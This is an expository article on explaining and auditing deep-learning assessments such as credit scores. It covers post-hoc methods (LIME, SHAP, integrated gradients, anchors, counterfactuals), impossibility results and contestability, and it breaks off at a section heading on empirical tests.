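# Explaining and auditing the assessments of deep-learning systems

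## What it means to explain and to audit a deep-learning assessment

Deep learning creates software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that judges loan applications, engineers collect past applications whose outcomes they know, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network (a large mathematical function) until its outputs fit those outcomes. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists banks, hospitals and insurers among the users of such networks. An assessment is an output that judges a case, such as a credit score, a diagnosis, a risk level or a written verdict. Explaining an assessment means giving a person an account of why the model produced it. Auditing an assessment means checking it from outside, without relying on the claims of whoever built or sells the system.

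People wanted programs to explain their assessments before deep learning existed, and explanations were easier to provide then. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written them by hand, whereas a neural network has no such list.

### From an input to an assessment

A network takes in a case as a list of numbers, such as an applicant's income and years at an address, or the brightness of every pixel in a scan. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. One common function turns every negative sum into zero. The neurons in a layer work in parallel, their results become the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces the score.

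Training sets the network's weights, or parameters. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the score is from the known outcome, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over many examples. The slopes it calculates to find these directions are called gradients, and several explanation methods reuse them.

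Someone who has a network's weights can redo every multiplication and arrive at the same score, but she can't tell from the weights why the network gave that score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even that network had 941 weights, and image classifiers have millions. A single weight means little because its effect depends on the other weights and on the case. For example, a neuron that outputs zero for one applicant may be active for the next.

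Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that the weights of even a simple linear model can mislead. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Training also reinforces the use of any feature that correlates with the outcome. If basketballs are the only orange things in the training pictures, a classifier may label every orange object a basketball and still score well on test pictures from the same source. A true explanation of the classifier's output would mention the colour orange, but it would not be a good reason to think the object is a basketball.

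### The people around an assessment

How good an explanation is depends on who receives it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role. Operators give the system inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions informed by those outputs, decision-subjects are affected by the decisions, and examiners audit or investigate the system. The scheme also includes the system's builders and the people whose data trained it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies the scheme to a bank's credit-risk model, with employees as operators or executors and the loan applicant as the decision-subject.

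An operator who is not also the executor has to pass the output on. She is then an intermediary, a person who receives an assessment, interprets it and hands it to someone else who acts on it. The person who acts is the relying person, and the person the assessment is about is the affected person. For example, a radiologist reads a program's cancer score for a scan and writes a report, the treating physician relies on the report, and the patient is affected by the result. Roles are harder to assign in real cases. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient is the executor in a medical case, since the doctor answers for the treatment but the patient finally chooses it.

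The intermediary needs to know that she entered the right data, and she needs to understand the output well enough to answer questions about it. She may pass on everything or only a summary, so the relying person may see only her version of the system's explanation. The relying person needs grounds for accepting this particular assessment or setting it aside. Without them, he risks over-reliance, which means accepting an assessment when it is wrong. He may also have to defend his decision later, and Ras and colleagues doubt that anyone can justify following a network's recommendation without a satisfactory account of how it was produced.

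Wachter and colleagues list three aims of explanation for the affected person: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would have to change to get a better result next time. Contestation means showing that a decision was wrong to get it reversed. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision under the same rule. An applicant whose income the bank mistyped needs to contest the decision, because earning more would not correct the error.

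These interests can conflict. Lenders worry, with some reason, that applicants who understand a scoring model will game it. Lipton notes that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without changing her spending.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One way around the difficulty is to build an interpretable model, whose computation a person can follow directly. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes one that predicts a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It adds up contributions from individual features and pairs of features, and a physician can view each contribution as a graph. One graph showed asthma lowering the risk. The researchers who built the model traced this to the prompt, aggressive treatment that asthma patients with pneumonia in the data had usually received. A hospital that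 used the model to decide who could wait would have put those patients in danger. Because the asthma term was separate, a physician could spot it and set it to zero.

The other way is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure accounts for the output after the model has produced it. This leaves the model unchanged, so it works on networks that nobody designed to be understood. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against relying on such explanations. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, she reasons, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and if it agrees with the model in 90% of them, a person reading it cannot tell whether her own case is among the other 10%.

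An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model arrives at them. For example, a model might predict re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both features correlate with race in the American data, so a rule that mentions race could match the predictions rather well, even though the model makes no explicit use of race. Rudin wants courts to use interpretable models instead. Her example is a list of three rules about age and past crimes that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score widely used in American courts that takes in more than 130 factors.

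How widely this advice applies is debatable. Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful features, where she finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue in *Anchors* that almost no interpretable rule-based system is suitable for text or images, though Rudin replies that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. In any case, the system's builder chooses the model, and a patient or auditor faced with a finished network can only ask for a post-hoc explanation.

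The label "interpretable" doesn't guarantee anything either. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats it as a claim that needs testing like any other. The paper gives the example of attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that mark how strongly it draws on each word. Some researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on that interpretation.

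### Faithfulness and plausibility

Such a test should measure faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A complete list of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but would not convince anyone. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of re-offending with such an explanation and believes that it reflects the model's reasoning, and they write that this may be the worst case of all.

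Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging whether an explanation matches the model by asking people which explanations they like or by measuring whether explanations improve their decisions. They reason that a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would need no explanation. To show why better decisions are not enough, they describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false.

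Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that explanations can be strictly faithful, because an explanation simpler than the model loses information by definition. They would rather measure how faithful explanations are for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### How the main local methods work

Most post-hoc methods produce local explanations, which concern one output for one case. A loan model with only two yes/no inputs shows how these explanations differ. The lender grants the loan when the model's score is at least 0.5.

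| High income | Long residence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.2 |
| yes | no | 0.6 |
| no | yes | 0.3 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 |

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's assessment of one case by approximating the model near that case with a simpler one. The software first divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image. It then makes many copies with words removed or patches greyed out at random, and records the model's score for each copy. It fits a weighted sum with a limited number of terms to those scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For a patient whom a model judges to have flu, the explanation might show that sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts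 against it.

One of the paper's examples shows why explanations are useful. A classifier distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism.

**SHAP.** LIME and SHAP both yield feature attributions, a number for each input's contribution to the output. In LIME the numbers depend on settings that its designers chose by rule of thumb, such as what counts as close. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned instead to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Inputs join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in score when it joins. Since the credit depends on the order of joining, the rule averages over all possible orders:

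$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of inputs that excludes *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in that group, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in *S* are present. The exclamation mark means factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

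For the applicant with both a high income and a long residence, adding income first raises the score by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6, and adding residence then raises it by 0.3. Adding residence first raises the score by only 0.1, and adding income then raises it by 0.6. The averages are 0.5 for income and 0.2 for residence, which sum to the total rise of 0.7. The average of 0.5 does not show that a high income raises the score more for a long-standing resident than for a newcomer.

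The calculation treated a missing input as a "no". Lundberg and Lee instead fill in missing inputs with an average over the data, so their attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average score is 0.5, and the same applicant gets 0.275 for income and 0.125 for residence. Both sets of numbers are correct, but they use different baselines, so an intermediary's report that income "contributed 0.5" is incomplete unless it states the baseline.

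With twenty yes/no inputs there are more than a million groups to score, so in practice SHAP software estimates the values.

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) held the network's weights fixed and computed the gradient of a class's score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. This takes a single backward pass through the network, of the kind used in training. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute gradient among its colour channels. A bright spot marks a pixel where a slight change would change the score a lot, but it does not show what the network does with that pixel. Rudin prints a photograph of a husky whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

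**Integrated gradients.** A gradient at one point can also miss an input that matters. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from there on. A case with the value 2 sits on the flat part, so the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason for the high score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around this by choosing a neutral baseline, such as an all-black image, and following the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the actual case *x*. They add up the gradients along the way:

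$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the network's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The attributions sum to the difference between the case's score and the baseline's score, much as the Shapley values did for the loan.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley rule can still disagree. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole rise in the score to the input that ends at 1, because that input determines the score all along the straight line between the two points. The Shapley rule credits each input with half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. Their case for integrated gradients rested partly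 on proofs that no other method meets certain requirements, but other researchers later found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given new sets of requirements that, within a class of methods, only integrated gradients meets.

**Anchors.** An anchor is an if-then rule under which the model almost always makes the same decision, whatever the other inputs are. The software by Ribeiro and colleagues starts with an empty rule and tries adding each available condition. For each longer rule, it generates altered cases that satisfy the rule and estimates its precision, the share of those cases in which the model decides as it did for the original. It keeps the best condition and repeats until precision very probably exceeds a threshold, 95% in the paper. Among rules that qualify, it prefers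 those with wide coverage, meaning they apply to many cases. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor was a FICO score (the standard American credit score) of 649 or less, which led to the prediction "bad loan".

In the small loan model, "high income" is an anchor with perfect precision because every applicant with a high income gets the loan. The anchor doesn't include residence, although its SHAP value is 0.2. The two explanations are consistent because residence affects the score but never changes the decision at this threshold.

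**Counterfactuals.** A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. The standard illustration comes from Wachter and colleagues: an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that with £45,000 she would have received the loan. To find such a statement they search for an altered case *x′* that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

where *y′* is the desired score and *d* measures how far the altered case lies from the real one. They raise λ until the score comes close enough to the target. Their preferred distance divides each change by the typical spread of that feature and adds up the results, which favours changing few features over changing many slightly.

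In their law-school example, the network predicted grades for five students, two of them Black. For both Black students, the smallest change that would have produced an average predicted grade was to have a better exam score and be white. This counterfactual is worthless as recourse but gives rather strong grounds for contesting the prediction, since it shows that the prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because it describes only some of the things on which the output depends.

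### Auditing the model and auditing its explanations

An auditor of a model checks how often its assessments are right and whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups of people. An auditor of explanations checks whether the reasons people received match what the model computed. A lender might use a fair model but give applicants invented reasons, or it might faithfully explain a discriminatory model, so passing one audit is little evidence of passing the other. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be more useful than explanations of individual decisions when auditing a model for systematic bias.

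An auditor's access to the model determines which explanation methods she can use. With black-box access, she can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect the model's parameters and internal activity, but companies have reasons to refuse this, including trade secrets. LIME, anchors and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only black-box access, though that version of SHAP also needs some data to average over. Saliency maps and integrated gradients need white-box access because they use the model's gradients.

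Checking an explanation can be easier than producing it. Say the lender tells an applicant with a low income and a short residence that a longer residence would have secured the loan. The auditor submits the altered case and gets a score of 0.3, which is still a refusal, so the explanation is false. An attribution of 0.5 to income is harder to check, because the auditor needs all four scores and the lender's choice of starting point, and a realistic model has far more than four cases.

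An investigator also needs records. Tomsett and colleagues ask that a system either store each decision with its explanation or be able to regenerate the identical explanation later, and that it answer what-if questions as it would have at the time of the decision. That can require a lot of resources when a model keeps updating. Even with a frozen model, regenerating an explanation takes some care, since LIME alters copies of the input at random and a second run may not reproduce the first.

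No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Mathematical proofs can establish the most that an explanation could reveal, or that an auditor could ever verify, for whole classes of models. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives results of this sort for several of the methods above. Tests on real models assess whether explanations are faithful in practice, including heat maps and chains of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers use controlled experiments to learn whether people decide better with an explanation, and field studies to learn what intermediaries do with assessments in their daily work. Trials and reports of audits show how much outsiders found with the access they had. Court rulings and statutes determine what explanation an institution owes the affected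 person and who can compel it.

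## Proofs about what one explanation can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves, for a whole class of models, that SHAP and integrated gradients values do not reliably show whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output. An applicant who reads that her income contributed +0.275 to her credit score will probably conclude that a higher income would raise the score further, but a value from either method does not justify that conclusion.

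### Attributions and small changes

The theorem covers every feature attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the case's score and the average score over the baseline, as the SHAP values did in the loan example.

$$\sum_j \phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(X)$$

Here *x* is the case, φⱼ is the attribution to input *j*, and *X* is a random case from the baseline. When the baseline is a single case, the average is that case's score. A method is linear if it treats the inputs separately whenever the model does. For example, if the score is one function of income plus another function of residence, the attribution to income must be the same as if the income function were the whole score. SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, if the score has a gradient almost everywhere on the path from baseline to case.

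With one input and a baseline of 0, completeness alone fixes the attribution at *f*(*x*) − *f*(0). If *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), the score is 0 at both *x* = 1 and the baseline, so the attribution at *x* = 1 is 0, as if the input did not matter. But the slope at *x* = 1 is −1, so a small increase in the input lowers the score by about the same amount. If *f*(*x*) = *x*(3 − *x*), the attribution at *x* = 2 is +2 and the slope is again −1. An applicant who increased the input because its attribution was positive would lower her score.

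These examples have a general cause. The attribution compares the case with a baseline that may be far away, while the applicant is asking about small changes to the case. A flexible model can behave one way near the case and another on the way to the baseline. Each of the three models below scores 0 at the baseline and 1 at *x* = 1.

| Score from *x* = 0 to 0.8 | Score from *x* = 0.8 to 1.2 | Attribution at *x* = 1 | Effect of a small increase |
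|---|---|---|---|
| climbs to 0.8 | keeps climbing (*x*) | 1 | raises the score |
| climbs to 1 | stays at 1 | 1 | none |
| climbs to 1.2 | falls (2 − *x*) | 1 | lowers the score |

All three models get the same attribution, so nobody can tell them apart from the attribution alone. Models that behave identically near the case can also get different attributions. If the first model scored 5 at the baseline and came down to meet the same line at 0.8, its behavior near the case would not change, but its attribution would drop from 1 to −4.

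Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of sensitivity and specificity, as for a medical test. Suppose the applicant uses the attribution to decide whether her score would fall if her income rose. The sensitivity of her rule is the chance that she answers "fall" when that is true, and its specificity is the chance that she answers "rise" when that is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models in the class. They prove that specificity can be no higher than 1 − sensitivity, whatever rule she uses. She could reach that limit without the attribution, by tossing a coin, which gives one half for each, or by always giving the same answer. A rule may still work well on a particular model, but she can't know that from the attribution.

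The proof assumes that the input can vary around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. When the baseline is the training data, a single training example outside that range is enough. The proof also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size that turn negative sums into zero meet this condition because they compute functions made of straight-line pieces. Linear models are not rich enough, and for them an attribution does determine the effect of a change.

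The plain gradient, a simpler method, correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes. Its values in the table would be +1, 0 and −1. SHAP and integrated gradients can be wrong however small the change, because they depend on the distant baseline.

People do make the kind of inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio (a comparison of patients' survival). Those criteria may have had no effect, but a Shapley value near zero does not guarantee it.

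### Worst cases and real models

Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the worst-case theorem matters in practice. Even a correct theorem of this kind could matter little if training rarely produced the worst-case models.

One result is a calculation for very simple models, such as *f*(*x*) = *ax*² − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard bell curve and the case being explained is *x* = 1. If the baseline is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the attribution is 0.36*a* − 1 and the slope is 2*a* − 1. Their signs differ when *a* is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. The paper's general claim is that the signs differ at least a quarter of the time, but its proof depends on an unstated assumption that the baseline averages to zero. With a baseline of 0.8 alone, the signs differ only 2% of the time, so the average-case result is less robust than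 the main theorem.

The other is an experiment in which Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, recorded the true effect on the output, and checked whether the attributions predicted it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case, both at predicting the direction of the effect and at identifying the features that mattered. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images every method was near chance, though each feature was a single pixel, which rarely affects a classifier's output much.

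The test of direction was somewhat unfair to SHAP because it treated a larger attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. This can fail even for a linear model. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income. An applicant who earns £10,000 less than average gets an attribution of −0.1, although earning more would raise her score. If she knows the average income, she can correct for this by dividing the attribution by the difference between her income and the average. The experiment made no such correction, which probably accounts for some of the poor results. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which fits this explanation because no case can then lie below the baseline. However, people often read attributions without the correction, and the theorem holds with or without it.

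The best defence of these methods is that they address a different question. In the one-input examples, 0 and +2 correctly gave the difference between the score and the baseline's score. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods, including integrated gradients and the general-purpose version of SHAP, all fit a simple function to the model and differ only in the region where they fit it and how they measure the error. On this view, the mistake is using a method for questions about a region it was not fitted to. So a lender may truthfully report how the difference between an applicant's score and the average applicant's is divided among the inputs, as long as nobody treats the report as advice.

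For someone who does want to know the effect of a change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. Their procedure submits *n* altered cases at random and raises an alarm if the output moves. It never raises a false alarm, and for one input its sensitivity is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where ε is the smallest change in the output that counts, δ is how far the input may move, and *L* is a ceiling on the slope. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost depends heavily on the ceiling. If the slope can be as steep as 100, a sensitivity of 90% takes 575 queries. It also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and for ten inputs Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries even with a ceiling of 1. An auditor with black-box access could afford that, but an applicant with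 a letter from the bank has no access at all.

### Whether an explanation narrows down the model

An explanation that fails to predict the effect of a change might still reveal something else. Günther and colleagues, who later retitled their paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, therefore do not assume what the recipient wants to know. They represent her background knowledge as the set of functions that the model might be. She may know that the model is a decision tree (a series of yes/no questions about the inputs) with at most three questions on any path, or only that it is some differentiable function. Her score rules out every function that would have given her a different score, and the explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have come with a different explanation.

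Discarding a few functions is not enough, since the rest may still be able to do anything. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set, a standard measure of flexibility:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_\sigma\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)$$

To measure the complexity of the set 𝓕, we draw *n* random cases, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in 𝓕 whose scores agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average of this best agreement over many such draws. If the set can match random labels as well after the explanation as before it, the explanation has revealed nothing measurable about how the model treats other cases.

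The definition excludes some explanations that pass other tests. "The model refused you because it refused you" is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't let the applicant discard any models. The gradient of a decision tree helps her only slightly more. The tree's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and she can discard only the trees that have a step exactly at her own values.

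For the main methods, the answer depends on what the recipient already knows about the model.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if she knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function with limits on its slope and curvature |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
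| Anchor with precision of exactly 100% | (no such class found) | a decision tree, even of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that gives some case with the other decision | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual that gives the nearest such case, with proof | (no such class found) | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

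Curvature is how fast the slope changes. Limiting only the slope doesn't help, because the slope at one point could still differ from the slope nearby. Even a model that stays close to a straight line can have tiny, steep wiggles, and the gradient at the applicant's values would then describe a wiggle instead of the overall trend.

The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP averages over large parts of the data. It holds because the SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's overall average and on its scores for inputs that share at least one value with the case. A deep enough tree can give any labels to a finite set of other cases without changing that average or those scores. The same is true when the model is a sum of deep trees and each tree uses one input. For such a model, SHAP recovers each tree's contribution exactly, but only at the applicant's own values.

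The two explanations that remain informative on rich classes both guarantee something about a whole region. A perfect anchor guarantees the same decision for practically everyone who satisfies the rule. A proven nearest counterfactual guarantees that nobody closer to the applicant gets the other decision. Real software gives neither guarantee. Anchor software estimates precision from samples, and counterfactual software usually stops at a nearby case without proving that it is the nearest.

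A provider can also add a guarantee to an ordinary explanation. For gradients, it could attest local stability, meaning that the explanation changes no faster than a stated rate within a stated distance of the case. Günther and colleagues prove that this guarantee makes a gradient informative for any differentiable model with a known limit on its slope. Someone would then have to check the attestation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove bounds on how many queries an outsider needs to check explanations.

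Bilodeau and colleagues find gradients reliable, while Günther and colleagues find them uninformative, and both are right. A gradient gives the effect of a sufficiently small change, but without a limit on curvature nobody knows how small the change has to be, and the region where the gradient is accurate may contain no other applicant.

Günther and colleagues assume that explanations are calculated exactly, and their negative results hold even if the provider is trying to help. They also discuss the objection that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, not to identify the model. They reply that all these methods work by probing the model on other inputs, so the explanation and the model's behaviour on those inputs must constrain each other. Otherwise, the probing would have produced no information for the explanation to pass on.

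This seems right for anyone who wants to act on an explanation or check it. But the definition only sorts explanations into informative and uninformative. An explanation that removes even a little flexibility counts as informative, and nobody has worked out how much it must remove to be useful. The restricted classes can also include practical models, since researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. So some explanations of deep networks may still be informative, but the provider must show that the model is simple in the relevant sense or that the explanation is stable. Without that, Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods are fit for auditing or for high-risk uses.

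### From an explanation to a complaint

An informative explanation may still not tell an affected person what she needs to know. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking and contestation as backward-looking. The two require different information, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. For recourse, a loan applicant needs to know about things she can change, such as her savings, but her best evidence for contesting the decision often concerns things she can't change, such as her race or age. The lender has little reason to hide good advice, but it may well prefer that she never finds an error in its decision.

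The strength of a loan applicant's complaint depends on what she can show to be wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out four levels. A decision is normatively contestable if it gets the facts wrong, e.g. the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. It is epistemically contestable if it gets the odds wrong, e.g. the lender's policy is to lend to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, but it refuses an applicant whose true features give her a 60% chance. The two weaker levels concern cases close to the applicant's. In "somewhere contestability", the model makes a wrong decision for some such case, and in "somewhere inaccuracy", it merely gives some such case an inaccurate score.

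Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, even combined with sound common sense, reach only the two weaker levels. One of their examples uses a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and a decision tree of unlimited depth. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 and would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the loan amount a positive weight. It is absurd that asking for slightly more should help, so the tree has gone wrong somewhere. But perhaps the refusal was right and accepting the larger request would have been the mistake. (The tree was a deliberately bad one. It was right 68% of the time, and approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time.)

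An artificial case shows that this can happen. Let each applicant's chance of repaying equal *x*, so that those above 0.5 deserve a loan. The model's score rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0, and the model accepts scores above 0.5. An applicant at 0.2 scores 0.4 and is refused, while a similar applicant at 0.26 scores 0.52 and gets a loan. These decisions are inconsistent, but the wrong one is the loan to the applicant at 0.26. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME would report that the score falls as *x* rises, which is the opposite of what the score should do. Yet the model makes the right decision for everyone within 0.1 of her.

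All this assumes that the common-sense intuition is correct, because a conflict with a wrong intuition proves nothing. For example, a lender may have to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently even if they are alike in everything else, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

Explanations can still be useful for complaints. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and they ask only for the former. The German applicant can't prove that her refusal was wrong, but she has shown that the tree contradicts itself within 38 units of her request, and a lender that ignored this would be hard to defend. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave out ethical grounds for complaint, such as discrimination. A counterfactual that relies on a change of race, like those for the two Black law students, points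 to a fault in the person's own decision and not only in a nearby case.

### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards.

**Predictive multiplicity** means that equally well-supported models disagree about a case. A lender's model depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. The lender could train 100 models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and count how many refuse a particular applicant. Suppose 60 refuse her and 40 accept her. If she deserves the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 40 are. Either way, one of these models picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her.

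The bound is the smaller of the two shares. It can never exceed one half, so it cannot show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. It also describes a random draw of models, not the particular refusal she received. If all hundred models agree, the bound is zero, even though they could all be wrong. A near-even split does show that the refusal was close to arbitrary. That seems a good reason for a human to review the refusal, but on its own a weaker reason to reverse it than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest.

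**Wrong feature values** give the applicant a stronger case. If she proves that her true income differs from the one on file, and the model accepts her with the true figure, the lender can keep refusing her only if it doubts its own model. To find such an error, she has to see her data and be able to try the corrected values. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose mortgage application fails because the bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio, whereas showing her the record would expose any mistake in it.

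**Neglected overruling evidence** concerns facts that the model did not use. A student whom a program flags for cheating might present early drafts and a version history. Huang and Grote give a medical example. A model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, presumably because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassemia, and his problem is too much iron. The model may be accurate in general and still not be useful in his case.

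Freiesleben and colleagues support this kind of evidence with a theorem that if predictions are as good as the available information allows, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof works only when the lender's threshold is one half. Suppose a lender requires more than an 80% chance of repayment, and a group of applicants all look 85% likely to repay. It accepts them all, and 15% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into halves at 95% and 75%. The lender now refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and 40% of its decisions are wrong. Its total cost still falls, because a threshold of 80% implies that a bad loan costs four times as much as a missed good one. So the principle holds if errors are weighted by their cost, but a lender that uses more evidence may wrongly refuse more people.

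In practice the lender usually has no model that can use drafts or unusual diagnoses as input, so the affected person has to argue that they are relevant and negotiate the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues think European data protection law arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. They concede that providing it would cost money and might expose trade secrets.

Huang and Grote propose giving affected people a limited number of queries of their own choosing, with a case worker to help. This stops the decision-maker from picking a harmless counterfactual out of the many that are true. The case worker matters because people often don't know which of their circumstances are relevant. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case they discuss, may not have realised that his condition could affect a personality test. Confirming a counterfactual about his test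 score would not have been enough, since he also had to show that his illness lowered the score and that it had no bearing on the job.

Their account covers only fully automated decisions. When a human decision-maker takes advice from the model, the affected person also needs to know what the decision-maker thought of the model's assessment, which can't be learned by querying the model.

The limit on queries protects the model and the data behind it, because with enough answers an outsider could reconstruct the model or infer details of the data. But it also limits what a complainant can establish. A model might give the same answer when only an applicant's sex or only their race changes, but a different answer when both change together. With ten suspect attributes of two values each, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to try. A few well-chosen queries may therefore confirm a suspicion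 of discrimination, but they can't show that the model doesn't discriminate.

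## Tests of explanations for image and tabular models

The theorems cover the worst model in a class. To test explanation methods on ordinary trained models, researchers set up cases where they know something about the right explanation. If they scramble the model's weights, the explanation should change. If they plant a false cue in the training images, a good explanation should mark the cue. They can also ask experts to outline the part of an image that matters and check whether the heat map covers it.

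Failing such a test is stronger evidence against a method than passing is in its favor, because nobody knows what the correct heat map for a new patient looks like. A method that handles a pasted-on label correctly may still be wrong about the patient's scan.

### Scrambling the model

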